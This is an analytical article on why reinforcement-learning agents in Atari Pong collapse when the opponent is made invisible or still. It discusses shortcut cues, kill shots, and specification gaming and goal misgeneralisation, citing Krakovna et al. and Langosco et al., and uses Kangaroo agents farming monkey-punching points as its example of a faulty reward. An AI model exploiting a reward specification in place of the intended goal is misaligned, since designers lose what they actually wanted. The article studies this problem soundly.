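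45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4

The agent's paddle extends 8 pixels either side of its centre, so it can usually still return the ball when it is 4 pixels out of position. The edge zone that produces a steep shot is only 3 pixels wide, so the opponent's paddle is a poor guide for aiming one unless the agent corrects for that paddle's delay.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing as before. Their object-based agents and PPO agents that worked from the image dropped to the level of random play, and DQN agents did about as badly. Yet importance maps, which are similar to saliency maps, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, and gave no sign that the agents would fail to return a visible ball.

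The image-based agents had always seen the opponent's paddle in training, so their collapse may be partly due to the unfamiliar picture. The evidence is stronger for the object-based agents, because their decision trees show directly which positions they compare.

### Keeping the opponent still

Blüml and colleagues changed the opponent's behaviour without altering the picture. Their HackAtari collection contains more than 224 altered versions of Atari games, including one in which the Pong opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and, while the ball is heading for the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. Once the agent hits the ball back, the opponent can follow it again.

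This should make the game easier, if anything, because the opponent often starts its chase from the wrong height. Blüml and colleagues chose simplifications because a lower score on a harder game would show little about how an agent plays. They also tested 128 people, each on one of 15 games. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal game for 15 minutes and the altered one for another 15.

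The table gives average scores in Pong. The last column measures the change relative to the random-play score of −20.6, so −100% would mean a fall to random play. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that used a more complex network.

| Player | Normal opponent | Still opponent | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
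| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| Human beginners | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's performance may not have dropped at all, since the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. Its result shows that a Pong agent need not depend on a moving opponent. The human improvement is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap, only eight or nine people per game took part on average, and everyone played the altered version second, after more practice.

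A still opponent looks the same but also changes the rallies. If it starts moving late, it may hit the ball with a different part of its paddle and return it at an unfamiliar angle. This could explain some of the drop, but not the failures with an invisible opponent, which played normally. Because the two tests changed different things and most agents failed both, the results support each other.

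### Training against different opponents

Neuwirth and Riley ran into the same problem while building an exhibit where people could play Pong against an agent, described in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021). They wrote their own version of the game with two programmed opponents. One always followed the ball, like the Atari opponent. The other followed the ball only as it approached, and moved up or down at random when the ball was travelling away.

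Agents trained against the constant follower often scored all 21 points after about 6,000 rounds. The same kind of agent trained against the part-time follower still had not scored more than 15 after 10,000 rounds. But when Neuwirth and Riley played an agent trained against the constant follower against the part-time follower or a person, it did no better than random play.

The researchers suspected that the agent used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. If so, a more visible ball should make the paddle less necessary, so they increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6. The resulting agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a human player, although they give no scores for the games against a human.

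Their agents saw the ball particularly poorly because each input was the difference between two successive frames, in which a slow ball could cancel out and disappear. Agents that receive several complete frames have less need of a substitute for seeing the ball, but the flickering of the Atari ball may give them a similar reason to use one.

### Steep shots, memorised sequences and the paddle cue

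A Pong agent can score highly in at least three ways. It can exploit a weak opponent by hitting the ball at angles too steep for the opponent's paddle to reach. It can replay a memorised sequence of actions. Or it can use the opponent's paddle as a shortcut, a cue that works in the training game but that the task isn't meant to depend on. Blüml and colleagues describe shortcut learning as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

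An agent may combine these methods, but each should fail under different changes:

| Change to the game | Steep shots | Memorised sequence | Opponent's paddle as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Still work | Fails | Still works |
| Invisible opponent | Still work | Still works | Fails |
| Still opponent | Still work | Fails once a return differs | Fails |
| Faster opponent | Fail | Fails once the opponent reaches the shot | Still works |

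The agents whose performance collapsed against an invisible opponent were not replaying a fixed sequence, because a fixed sequence would have worked as well as before. None of these studies included a faster opponent, which would most directly test how much an agent's success depends on the opponent being slow.

Delfosse and colleagues also showed that the steep shot doesn't depend on the paddle cue. They removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position. The new agents also won when the opponent was invisible, by hitting steep shots that it had trouble catching.

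This suggests an ordinary explanation for the low saliency on the opponent's paddle in the 2018 maps. An agent that always aims for a steep return gains little from tracking the opponent's position, so we would expect low saliency there even if the game were unpredictable.

### Whether the kill shot exploits the specification

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for specification exploitation and define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

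The kill shot arguably counts as specification exploitation because Krakovna and colleagues define a specification broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. In Pong, that environment includes the program that moves the left paddle. If designers want general skill at Pong but reward an agent only for beating one slow program, the reward doesn't fully measure what they want. Krakovna and colleagues also count agents that exploit faults in a simulator, such as a robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The opponent's limited speed could be seen as a similar fault.

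The argument against calling the kill shot specification exploitation is that anyone who wins a point at Pong does so by hitting the ball where the opponent can't reach it. The upturned block wasn't the stack its designer wanted, but a designer who wanted a good Pong player would have no reason to reject a steep shot. Krakovna and colleagues consider it unimportant whether an agent uses a loophole when Atari games serve only as a benchmark for learning algorithms. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the upturned block to Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo, and know of no objective way to separate the good solutions from the bad.

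The disagreement is mostly about what the designers wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this explicit in its test environments by adding a performance score that the agent never sees. The problem is one of specification if that score differs from the reward, and one of robustness if the two are the same but the agent still does badly.

Atari Pong has no second score of this kind. If the aim is to win points against the scripted opponent, the reward measures exactly that, and the kill shot is good play. If the aim is to beat a wide range of opponents, training against one scripted opponent is too narrow, but the shot may still be useful. The term "specification exploitation" therefore fits the choice of a single opponent better than it fits the shot.

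### Kangaroo, where the reward itself is at fault

The Atari game Kangaroo is a clearer case. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching brings in more reward overall than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

Their object-based agents averaged 2,777 points without extra guidance, close to the human reference score of 3,035, but did not complete the level. Agents given an added reward for moving towards the joey completed it and averaged 4,050 points, so the unguided agents had not found the highest-scoring strategy.

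Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, which left a safe route to the joey. Without these dangers, their PPO agents' average score fell from 13,525 points to zero, while human players improved from 460 to 2,431.

In Pong, an agent scores only when the ball gets past the opponent, so the reward matches the stated aim of the game. This is not true of Kangaroo, where an agent can earn a high score without pursuing the game's aim.

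### Overfitting and goal misgeneralisation

Overfitting better describes the failures with altered opponents. Neuwirth and Riley attribute their agents' poor results against new opponents to situations that never came up in training. It is harder to tell whether the 2018 agent's kill shot was overfitted. The shot relies on a limit of the scripted opponent, but a person with a slow paddle might miss it too.

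Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, which can happen even if the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

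Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the changed environment, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed rule. For a recorded sequence of play τ, the second condition is

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side averages the probability of τ over possible goals, and the right side averages it over possible fixed rules. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

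The kill shot earns a high reward in the game the agent trained on, so it does not meet the first condition. The agent's collapse against an invisible opponent does, but an agent that plays no better than random is hardly pursuing another goal competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "capability misgeneralisation" for this kind of failure.

Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless describe their Pong result as goal misalignment and compare it with CoinRun. They could be right if the agents had learned to keep level with the opponent's paddle as a goal in itself. Against the still opponent, such an agent would move its paddle to the height where the opponent stopped and stay there. Without evidence of this behavior, the simpler explanation is that the agents misjudged the height of the ball, which is a failure of capability.

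### What each remedy fixes

Sticky actions make memorised sequences unreliable but do little about the other two habits. Delfosse et al. and Blüml et al. both trained agents with sticky actions, and most of those agents still failed when the opponent changed.

Varying the opponent during training could reduce an agent's reliance on the paddle cue and on a slow opponent. If the opponent sometimes stands still, its paddle is no longer a reliable guide to the ball, and if it is sometimes faster, the same steep shot will not always win. A little variety may be enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. But in a maze game where the reward was always near one corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the reward's position over quite a large area. Variety can also make learning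 harder, as Neuwirth and Riley's part-time follower shows.

Removing the opponent from the agent's input stops the agent from relying on the opponent's paddle as a cue and leaves the steep shot intact. Someone must first identify the misleading cue, which is much easier with a readable decision tree than with an ordinary neural network. The change could also handicap the agent against a better opponent, because it may need to see the other paddle to decide where to aim.

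Extra reward can direct an agent to the right cue or correct a faulty objective. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded agents for staying level with the ball, and the agents learned to play without relying on the opponent. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that added rewards can change which behaviour is best. Delfosse and colleagues saw this in Skiing, where they rewarded an agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add a reward for speed.

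### Strong agents with weak world models

A high score in Pong is also poor evidence that an agent has learned how the game works. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents that each learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, and use it as a simulator for practice. Four of the five averaged between 17.7 and 20.8 points in real Pong, while the fifth, DreamerV3, averaged −5.5.

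The researchers froze each finished world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it and then tested that policy in the real game. For the four strong agents, the new policies' average scores ranged from −9.6 down to −21.0 (the lowest possible score). DreamerV3's new policy scored −20.9. The main comparison used only one trained agent of each type, but each strong agent's new policy scored more than 29 points below its original policy.

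Lu and colleagues also let a separate Pong policy play inside the frozen models. The ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in one model the paddle did not respond properly to the chosen action. These faults had been hard to notice because the games looked consistent when the agents' original policies played.

One possible explanation is that a world model only has to be accurate for the situations its agent currently encounters, because training keeps correcting it with data from the real game. To test this, the researchers froze the models partway through training and let the policies keep learning. Two agents got worse and a third showed a weaker effect, but a fourth did not decline and the fifth showed no consistent pattern. This is therefore at most part of the explanation.

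These models predicted the ball poorly too, perhaps because it covers so few pixels that errors in predicting it add little to the total error. When Lu and colleagues gave the ball extra weight in training, policies trained inside the models improved for four of the five designs. The new policies from the DIAMOND design did best, but they still lost by an average of one point. The original DIAMOND agent had won by nearly 20.
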